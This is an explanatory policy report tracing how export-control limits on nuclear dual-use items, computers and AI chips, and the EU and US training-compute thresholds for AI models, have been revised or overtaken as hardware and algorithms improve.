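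The Nuclear Suppliers Group made modest changes in 2023. Its *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) covers three dual-use entries and gives a reason for each, far more explanation than the governments offered when they removed oscilloscopes. The change to the entry for composite tubes completed work left over from the review. The governments had raised the maximum diameter to 650 millimetres for filament-winding machines in 2012 and for centrifuges by 2013, but left it at 400 for tubes. For about a decade, the dual-use list covered a machine for winding 500-millimetre tubes but not the tubes themselves, although the trigger list did cover rotor tubes made specially for centrifuges.

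This gap was more serious than the one for machines. A machine can often wind many sizes, but a tube has only one diameter, so raising the maximum added every tube between 400 and 650 millimetres across that meets the other conditions. The governments also limited the entry to tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres. Some invented tubes, all made of a listed fibre material, show the combined effect.

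| Inside diameter | Wall thickness | Before July 2023 | From July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 5 mm | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 300 mm | 20 mm | Licence needed | No licence |
| 500 mm | 5 mm | No licence | Licence needed |
| 500 mm | 20 mm | No licence | No licence |

This kind of revision is better than simply changing a number, because the governments extended the control to the tubes that concerned them and exempted thick-walled ones in the same amendment. The form introduced in 2010 includes a question about related entries to prevent such mismatches, but it evidently did not prevent this one.

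The governments also revised the entry for columns that separate hydrogen isotopes by distillation at very low temperatures, a way of producing heavy water. The entry had covered columns designed for pressures of 0.5 to 5 megapascals, and it now covers 0.1 to 1. The change brought a column designed to run at 0.2 megapascals under control and released one designed for 3. The governments cited new production techniques. They also replaced a maximum temperature of 35 kelvin with a range of 15 to 35. The new lower bound leaves little gap in coverage, because hydrogen freezes at about 14 kelvin.

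The third amendment concerns platinum-coated catalysts for recovering tritium and producing heavy water. It limits the control to wet-proofed catalysts and extends it to those used for upgrading heavy water. The NSG describes the overall result as a smaller control.

The Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), the British government's notice of changes for 2025, includes all three entries, and the regulations took effect on 20 May. The NSG issued another amended dual-use list in July 2024, and the EU adopted it, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Commission signed the EU regulation on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November.

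In 2025 the NSG amended the entry for turboexpanders, turbines that cool a gas by letting it expand. It lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines run, and added helium to the entry.

### Consensus since 2022

The NSG continued to agree changes after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although it decides by consensus and Russia is a member along with the United States and most European countries. The governments agreed changes at their Warsaw meeting that June. The letter that sent the new dual-use list to the IAEA in July, reproduced in an IAEA circular of September 2022, lists Russia among the governments behind it. The members agreed further changes in each of the next three years.

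The Wassenaar Arrangement has had more trouble agreeing on changes. Mondaq's legal commentary *EU updates dual use export control list* reports that the EU has added items to its own list that most Wassenaar members supported but some had blocked. Agreement may be easier in the NSG because the United States, Russia and China all have an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas Wassenaar covers conventional arms and advanced technology that they want for themselves or want to deny each other.

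It is harder to tell whether members now block proposals that they would have accepted before 2022, because the NSG keeps its discussions confidential and publishes only what it agrees. It changed three dual-use entries in 2023 and one in 2025. The review made 54 changes, but it covered both lists and dealt with a long backlog. The lower number since then could mean that members are blocking proposals or that less needed fixing. Members can still reach consensus on technical corrections such as the tube diameter. Consensus would be much harder to reach in another review of the whole list, which the NSG has not attempted since 2013.

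## Computer performance limits, from the 1990s to AI chips

Computers improved far faster than machine tools, drives or cameras, so governments had to revise the limits on them far more often. These limits came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, and after 1996 from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over most of CoCom's work. They did not come from the NSG's list. The United States also added its own limits. CoCom could block a member's sale, but under Wassenaar, as in the NSG, each government decides its own licences.

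### A measure made for regulators

CoCom's 1954 list covered all electronic computers "other than office calculating machines". As companies began to buy computers, CoCom's members tried to single out the powerful ones by processing power, memory structure and internal connections. Evans describes how new designs got around each definition in turn.

The personal computer made the problem worse, because factories around the world were making millions of small machines that nobody could track. In January 1985 the United States therefore stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT. It had agreed in 1984 to control the fastest computers jointly with Japan, its only serious competitor. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of computer export controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), reports that the two governments at first listed about ten models by name. American officials treated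 a new machine as a supercomputer if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second, but they did not publish the rule, and manufacturers complained that decisions seemed arbitrary.

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called composite theoretical performance, which gives a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor the formula is:

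MTOPS = R × (1/3 + L/96)

R is the number of operations the processor can perform each second, in millions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, and for 32-bit numbers it equals two-thirds, so less precise operations count for less. If several processors share one memory, the formula counts the fastest in full and each of the others at 75%. Four 64-bit processors that each perform 100 million operations a second therefore score 100 + 3 × 75, or 325 MTOPS.

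The formula suited officials because they could calculate a figure for almost any design from facts about the hardware alone. Manufacturers had no use for it beyond licensing. Evans calls it a completely made-up metric and reports that companies had to take new measurements during production to find out whether they needed a licence.

The measure was also only a rough guide to what a computer could do. Its formula leaves out software and takes little account of how quickly data moves around the machine. Goodman and colleagues found that some military uses, such as command and communications systems, depend mostly on links between computers, which the measure hardly reflects.

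### Limits from 1992 to 2006

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers and set a limit for each. The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and the tier 3 limit after that. Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Most of the later figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress.

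| Announced or published | Limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure |

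The figures for 1996, 1999 and February 2000 apply to civilian buyers. Military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS from 1996, which the July 1999 announcement raised to 6,500. The United States dropped the distinction later in 2000.

Over these ten years the limit in MTOPS rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. The NSG kept its 6-micrometre limit for machine tools throughout. American officials could move faster partly because they did not always wait for other governments. In 1993 they wanted to raise the limit agreed with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. By 2002 they had raised the American limit to 190,000, while Wassenaar's stayed at 28,000.

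### When workstations became supercomputers

The 195 MTOPS limit was out of date within a year. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian company whose computers produced the special effects for the film *Jurassic Park*. An employee asked him to raise the limit because the company was now building workstations (desk-side computers for engineers and designers) that exceeded it. These workstations legally counted as supercomputers, so exporting them could require security measures such as round-the-clock surveillance and a log of what the buyer ran on them. Such measures made little sense for machines that film studios bought.

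Ordinary desktops reached that level later. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about 30 to 60 times as fast as the supercomputer defined in 1992. If the United States had kept its 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS, the faster home computers would have been controlled. The 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS would have been only just high enough to exclude them.

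Officials knew this would happen, but they had to guess when. Evans reports that a proposed change to the Wassenaar list took about two years to become national law, and that a computer's performance was likely to double in that time, though nobody was sure. Suppose the best ordinary computer scores 800 MTOPS and governments propose a limit of 1,000. If performance doubles before the limit becomes law, the best ordinary computer will score 1,600 and need a licence from the first day. If governments propose 2,000 instead, but performance grows by only half, to 1,200, the new limit exempts every machine between 1,200 and 2,000, including some that few ordinary customers would have bought.

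Export records from the late 1990s suggest that the controls caught far more computers than they needed to. Under a 1997 law, American companies had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 4,092 computers that the government approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. Only 141, or about 3.4%, needed a licence, which would have indicated a possible link to the military or to weapons programmes. A licence requirement does not prove that a buyer had bad intentions, so the share of computers meant for such buyers was presumably lower.

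### The range in which a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to choose a limit that did not depend on how loudly the industry complained. They argued that controlling computers makes sense only under three conditions:

- Some important military task needs a powerful computer and can't be done properly without one.
- A country of concern has the skills to carry out that task.
- Governments can actually keep such computers from that country.

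These conditions set a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control, either because it is too common or because the country of concern can make it. A limit below this figure burdens manufacturers without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the least computing power, above the lower bound, that some task of concern requires. If the limit is set higher than that, a buyer can obtain a computer good enough for the task.

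The researchers estimated the lower bound from how computers were made and sold. A small machine is easier to smuggle than a large one that needs liquid cooling and a special power supply. A company that sells directly to its customers knows where its computers go, but workstation makers sold through dealers, who might resell them. The researchers also allowed up to two years for a new model to spread through the market. For the upper bound, they asked engineers to name the smallest computer on which they could do a given job, and looked up its score in MTOPS.

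The slowest computer that can do a job is often much slower than the one people use. Engineers designing a fighter aircraft use the fastest machine they can afford, because quick results let them try more designs, but a foreign engineer who waits until the next morning for each result can still design the aircraft. Deadlines matter more in codebreaking. If a key is useful for only 24 hours and a computer takes a week to find it, the codebreakers need a machine at least seven times as fast.

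In mid-1995 the researchers put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of weapons research and development tasks that started at about 7,000 and a group of military operations tasks that started at about 10,000. The second group included detailed battlefield weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test.

The government's civilian limit of 7,000, which took effect in January 1996, was at the top of that range. Its military limit of 2,000 was well below the bottom, so by that test, determined military buyers could be expected to get such computers anyway. Some did, including Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules, after the United States had repeatedly refused to approve such exports.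 Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations. The limit still had some use, because the purchase was illegal and American officials therefore had grounds to demand the computers back.

The range did not stay open for long. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By their forecast, the civilian limit of 7,000 was too low to enforce by 1997, but the government kept it until 1999. They also expected the lower bound to pass the starting point of both groups of tasks by 2000. The minimum for any task also tends to fall, because better software does the same job with less computing. The range could reopen only if a new task of concern needed much more power than ordinary computers could supply.

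This supports frequent reviews, and the researchers recommended one at least every twelve months. It also supports planning for a control's removal, because officials should drop a control once no threshold can separate civilian uses from weapons uses. Among the entries on the NSG's list, the oscilloscope entry probably comes closest to that point, since repair shops and weapons testers could use the same instruments.

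The test depends on good information about both bounds, which was scarce. The researchers had about three months for the study and warned that data on military computing were often poor or missing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the study as a key element in the decision to raise the limits, but also identifies two significant limitations in it. What counts as "uncontrollable" is also partly a matter of judgement, because a government willing to spend more on tracking computers can raise the lower bound.

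### Many small computers instead of one large one

The limits applied to single computers, so a buyer could try to reach the same performance by combining several uncontrolled ones. India, which had no factory that could make advanced processors, did this with processors on open sale. In 1986 its weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Annoyed by such conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 Intel processors with chips that passed data between them, and reached a peak of 1.5 billion floating-point operations a second. By 1995 India had installed more than 30 Param machines, some of them in Canada, France and Germany.

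Expandable machines offered an easier route. Many servers of the 1990s were sold with a few processors and empty slots for more. An exporter could accurately declare a machine with four processors, which fell below the limit, and the buyer could later add twelve more by switching it off, inserting circuit boards and switching it on again.

The buyer could also connect complete computers through a network, which is called clustering. Evans argues that this ended meaningful control of computers. By the time people could link machines around the world into a supercomputer of any size, everyone understood the limit's wording, but it no longer described anything that mattered. Wassenaar kept the entry mainly to catch large single purchases of hardware, and turned its attention to the software that makes networked computers work together.

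Clusters work best, however, on problems that can be divided into independent parts. When the parts depend on each other, the processors can spend much of their time waiting for data, because a cluster's network is much slower than the connections inside a single machine. In 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a purpose-built high-performance computer. Experts had also told GAO that a home-made cluster could be harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software would do automatically.

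Clustering therefore weakened the limits more for some tasks than for others. It also became cheaper and easier every year, so the Defense Department's 2001 finding was bound to become outdated soon.

### GAO's objections to the increases

American law required the president to justify each increase to Congress. The justification had to cover the foreign supply of the newly freed computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses could affect national security. GAO reviewed several of these justifications and found them inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the justification for raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS because it left out military uses and their effects. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) is the most detailed of these reviews and covers the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

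The government argued that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. Such a server came close to 190,000 MTOPS. Officials named ten companies as suppliers, based on what the industry had told them. GAO contacted all ten in May 2002 and found that only one, Unisys, was making the server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make it, because they saw no software or customers for it.

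The existing limit also placed little burden on exporters. In 2001 American companies applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and officials approved 15. Raising the limit would save the industry a few applications a year, far less relief than officials had expected from the oscilloscope change.

GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The officials who prepared the justification told GAO that they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, without considering what a foreign military could do with the machines. They had therefore estimated only the lower of the two bounds in Goodman's test.

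The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted some gaps but maintained that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control. If that was right, the military uses hardly mattered, because an unenforceable limit could not prevent them. But then setting a new limit made little sense, and the government had not put the argument in its report to Congress. GAO was right that the increase came too early. It was probably early by only a year or two, since computers were improving so quickly, but waiting would have cost the industry very little because so few applications were at stake.

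GAO suggested that Congress insist on the full analysis before any further increase. GAO later recorded the suggestion as closed and not implemented.

### A simpler measure in 2006

By then hardly anyone defended MTOPS. Wassenaar adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States followed in April 2006. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, which manufacturers already measured for their own purposes. The result is given in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations a second.

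The weight depends on the type of processor. It is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. A vector machine therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 teraflops, while a machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops. This made the limit looser for computers built from common parts than for specialised ones.

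The 2006 measure ignored calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which seemed harmless at the time because scientists and weapons designers mostly needed 64-bit precision. But AI developers train models mainly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, because the models tolerate small rounding errors and chips process shorter numbers much faster. A chip could therefore be excellent for AI and still score poorly under the 2006 measure.

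### AI chips since 2022

Evans wrote in 2014 that governments had largely stopped using export controls to restrict the spread of computers. In October 2022 the United States started again, this time with the chips used for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send a chip to China if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

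The score, which the bureau later named total processing performance, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,992. Multiplying by length solves the problem with the 2006 measure, because a chip designer cannot lower the score by switching to shorter numbers.

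The condition on data exchange was easier to get around. Nvidia made two versions of its chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which processed AI workloads as fast as the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit but needed no licence. As with the steel bowl, a second condition had exempted a product that was good enough for the use the controls were meant to prevent. The slower connection made it harder to train a model on many chips at once, but engineers could partly compensate with careful programming.

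In October 2023 the bureau removed the condition on data exchange. Any chip designed for data centres with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. To prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, the bureau added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and lower limits applied to a second group:

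- a score of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just over 1% below the first of these limits. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9, about 9% below the second limit.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
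|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Unlike most buyers of the 599 Hz drives, buyers of the H20 wanted as much performance as they could get. The 2023 limits did not count memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model, because the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating. The limits therefore held back the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

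The 2023 rule also covered a consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300 on the rule's performance measure, and the company released a slightly slower version for China. Like the Silicon Graphics workstation thirty years earlier, the card had become fast enough to be regulated as a different kind of product.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and based the requirement on the speed of its memory and connections. That summer it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider applications for more powerful chips case by case, where it had previously expected to refuse them. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and reads its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second, meets both conditions,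 although it scores more than six times as high as the H20. Every sale to China still needed a licence. The bureau also capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, which limits how many chips buyers can combine, in addition to the limits on each chip's performance.

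## How cheaper hardware and better algorithms overtake training-compute thresholds

A limit on AI chips applies to each chip, so buyers can try to make up for slow chips by using more of them. A training-compute threshold applies to the total number of calculations used to train a model, whatever hardware performs them. In the EU, developers have extra safety duties if training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

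Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford training runs above a fixed compute threshold, which leads to over-capture. Better algorithms lead to under-capture, because developers can then use runs below the threshold to reach capabilities that once required runs above it. The same threshold can have both problems at once.

### What the thresholds count

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer shows the model a huge quantity of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Engineers estimate the work involved with a rule of thumb:

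training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it already knows roughly where the model will fall relative to the threshold.

One can also estimate a training run's total compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 5,300 of these chips would take ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

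Heim and Koessler also explain why training compute appeals to regulators. Models trained with more compute have tended to predict text better, and models that predict text better have tended to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they behave in unintended ways. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

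The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a capability test, but it can't easily cut training compute without making the model worse. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies, at least at first.

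Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general text. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among general models. The EU AI Act's recitals use a wider count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, California also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The choice made little difference in 2024 but matters more now that developers put much more compute into these later stages.

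### Where the thresholds apply

| Measure | Threshold | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | More than 10²⁶ operations | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

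The European Commission's official text of *Article 51* still gave the original EU threshold on 27 July 2026. A model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, although providers of models that were already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

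In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order, and his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that Biden had issued in his last days in office. These decisions left regulation by compute threshold to the states.

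California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, but objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law. Both laws could still lose their force, because the White House wants federal legislation to override state AI rules.

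### What a training run costs

Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run in 2024 would cost $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. They assumed a developer could rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they considered optimistic. At that price, $7 million buys about 3.9 million chip-hours, enough to run 5,400 chips for a month.

The estimate also implies that each chip performs about 710 trillion useful operations a second, or 72% of its maximum for 16-bit numbers. Large training runs usually achieve closer to 40%. At 40%, the 2024 costs would be roughly $13 million and $130 million.

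Prices have probably fallen since then. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that AI chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend continued, the same runs cost slightly less than half as much in late 2026.

| Size of run | Heim and Koessler's figure for 2024 | With chips at 40% of maximum speed | Both figures projected to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $7 million | $13 million | $3 million to $6 million |
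| 10²⁶ | $70 million | $130 million | $33 million to $60 million |

The last column is a projection, and market rents may differ from it because they also depend on demand. A chip shortage can keep rents high even as chips improve. The figures leave out staff, failed runs and the experiments before a large run, so a developer needs a considerably bigger budget than the table shows. Still, many companies that could never afford to compete with the largest laboratories can now afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

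The first version of the RAISE Act would, unusually, have raised its real compute threshold as hardware improved, without any new legislation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and it would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶ once prices halved. The cost condition would have spared newcomers, but it would also have exempted more and more models above 10²⁶ operations.

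Lawmakers dropped the cost condition and followed California, which reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that crosses 10²⁶ operations because chips have become cheap still has some duties but avoids most of the burden. A company above the revenue line that crosses the threshold has the heaviest duties too, however little its training run cost.

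### How many models cross the thresholds

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put a few more above that level, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Nobody had reported a general model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nine months later the numbers were about 30 and 2, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train well-known models, and forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

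| | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, approximate count | 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Their method starts with all the compute used for AI and then divides it up. They had two estimates of how fast the total grows each year, 3.4 times from a detailed analysis of chip supply and 6.3 times from past training runs. They averaged the two, giving the first three times the weight of the second, and got about 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

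They then split the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models that each used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that pattern holds while the total grows, most training compute will soon go into runs above any fixed threshold.

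A steady rate of growth from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 would give about 48 in April 2026 and nearly 60 in October. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. At the steady rate, only about a dozen would pass it between April and October. The forecast may therefore be too low, and Kumar and Manning had warned that it might be, because Epoch AI's data cover only notable models. However, Bertuzzi reported an expectation, not a count, and even a count would depend on outsiders' estimates because developers publish so little about their training runs.

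The number of models with legal duties could be lower than forecast, because some Chinese models never reach the European market and the EU's rules may not cover image generators. It could also be higher, because a company that modifies someone else's model can be treated as its provider and acquire duties of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

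The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In 2023 a training run at that threshold was within a factor of five of the largest. By April 2025 two models had used more than ten times the threshold, so a new model just above it is now unlikely to rival the leaders. Covering more models is not over-capture in itself, since all of them might be dangerous, but the threshold now covers models that probably don't meet the Act's own definition. Providers can contest the presumption, but only model by model, and officials must read every argument.

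### How fast algorithms reduce the compute required

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find a better model design, cleaner training data or a better training method. Suppose that it grows g times a year. A capability that needs an amount C of compute today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years. The time for the requirement to fall to a tenth is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is exactly ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. After t years, a model with the capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵, and any further progress takes it below the European threshold as well.

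Researchers disagree widely about g. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They used a statistical model to separate the gains due to larger runs from those due to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for the same quality of prediction halved about every eight months, which makes g nearly 3. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g of 5.3 to 1.8.

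Epoch AI arrived at a figure of about 6 in December 2025. It linked the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale of capability, so that it could compare the training compute of similarly capable models from different years, even if they had never been run on the same test.

The same month, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building more powerful AI, published a much higher estimate. The team picked out models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given benchmark score with less compute than any earlier model. The trends through these models gave a g of about 16 or about 60, depending on how the team averaged the trends. The team presented this as a quick analysis that could contain serious mistakes.

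| Estimate | g | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a fivefold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 6 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. Suppose the first model to reach some score takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A year later, a typical developer needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, but the most efficient developer needs only 5 × 10²³. An analysis of all the models would find a threefold efficiency gain that year, an analysis of only the most efficient models would find a twentyfold gain, and both would be correct.

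The researchers also differed in whether they measured how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pre-training, or benchmark scores, which also reflect everything the developer does afterwards. Some of those later gains are narrow, because a developer can train a small model to do well on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. A small model may also have learned from a larger one, and nobody adds the larger model's compute to the small model's total.

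The record-holders are the relevant group for under-capture, because a threshold fails as soon as one developer can get a dangerous capability with little compute. But benchmark scores probably overstate how completely these small models have caught up, so 60 looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

Even the slowest of the three rates is fast compared with legislation. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, after training it with about five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a threefold gain each year, another developer could have matched it at the threshold by about June 2025, two months before the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply.

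Better hardware and algorithms together lower the cost of a capability faster than either does alone. If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. With a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency as well, the cost of a capability would fall by a factor of about 4.2 each year, so one that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $4 million two years later. With a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, it would cost $1 million.

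### Leading developers also benefit

Efficiency helps leading developers as well as those who are behind, which makes it less alarming that a compute threshold misses some capable models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the same investment.

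Suppose some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and one laboratory can use that much while a smaller company can use only 10²⁵. Efficiency triples every year and neither increases its compute. After 2.1 years the smaller company reaches the capability. By then the laboratory can train a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, so it is as far ahead as before.

A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the most capable models, as long as their developers keep using very large training runs. This helps with new dangers, because the developers that invest the most in compute will normally encounter them first. A threshold is much less useful once a capability has become familiar and cheap, because developers below the threshold can then have it too.

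The delay between the two stages gives governments and companies some time to prepare. If a leading model is good at breaking into computer systems, software companies can use it to find and repair weaknesses before weaker developers catch up. The smaller company in the example takes just over two years to catch up with a threefold gain in efficiency, but less than seven months with a sixtyfold gain, which leaves little time to repair the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

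### Capability that training compute misses

The laws assume that a model with more training compute is more capable. Several common techniques weaken that link, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and extra compute at run time among the main reasons fixed thresholds erode.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of examples with it takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes another 5 × 10²⁴. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the student's total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. On a natural reading of the rules, the teacher's own training doesn't count, although the student's abilities depend on it.

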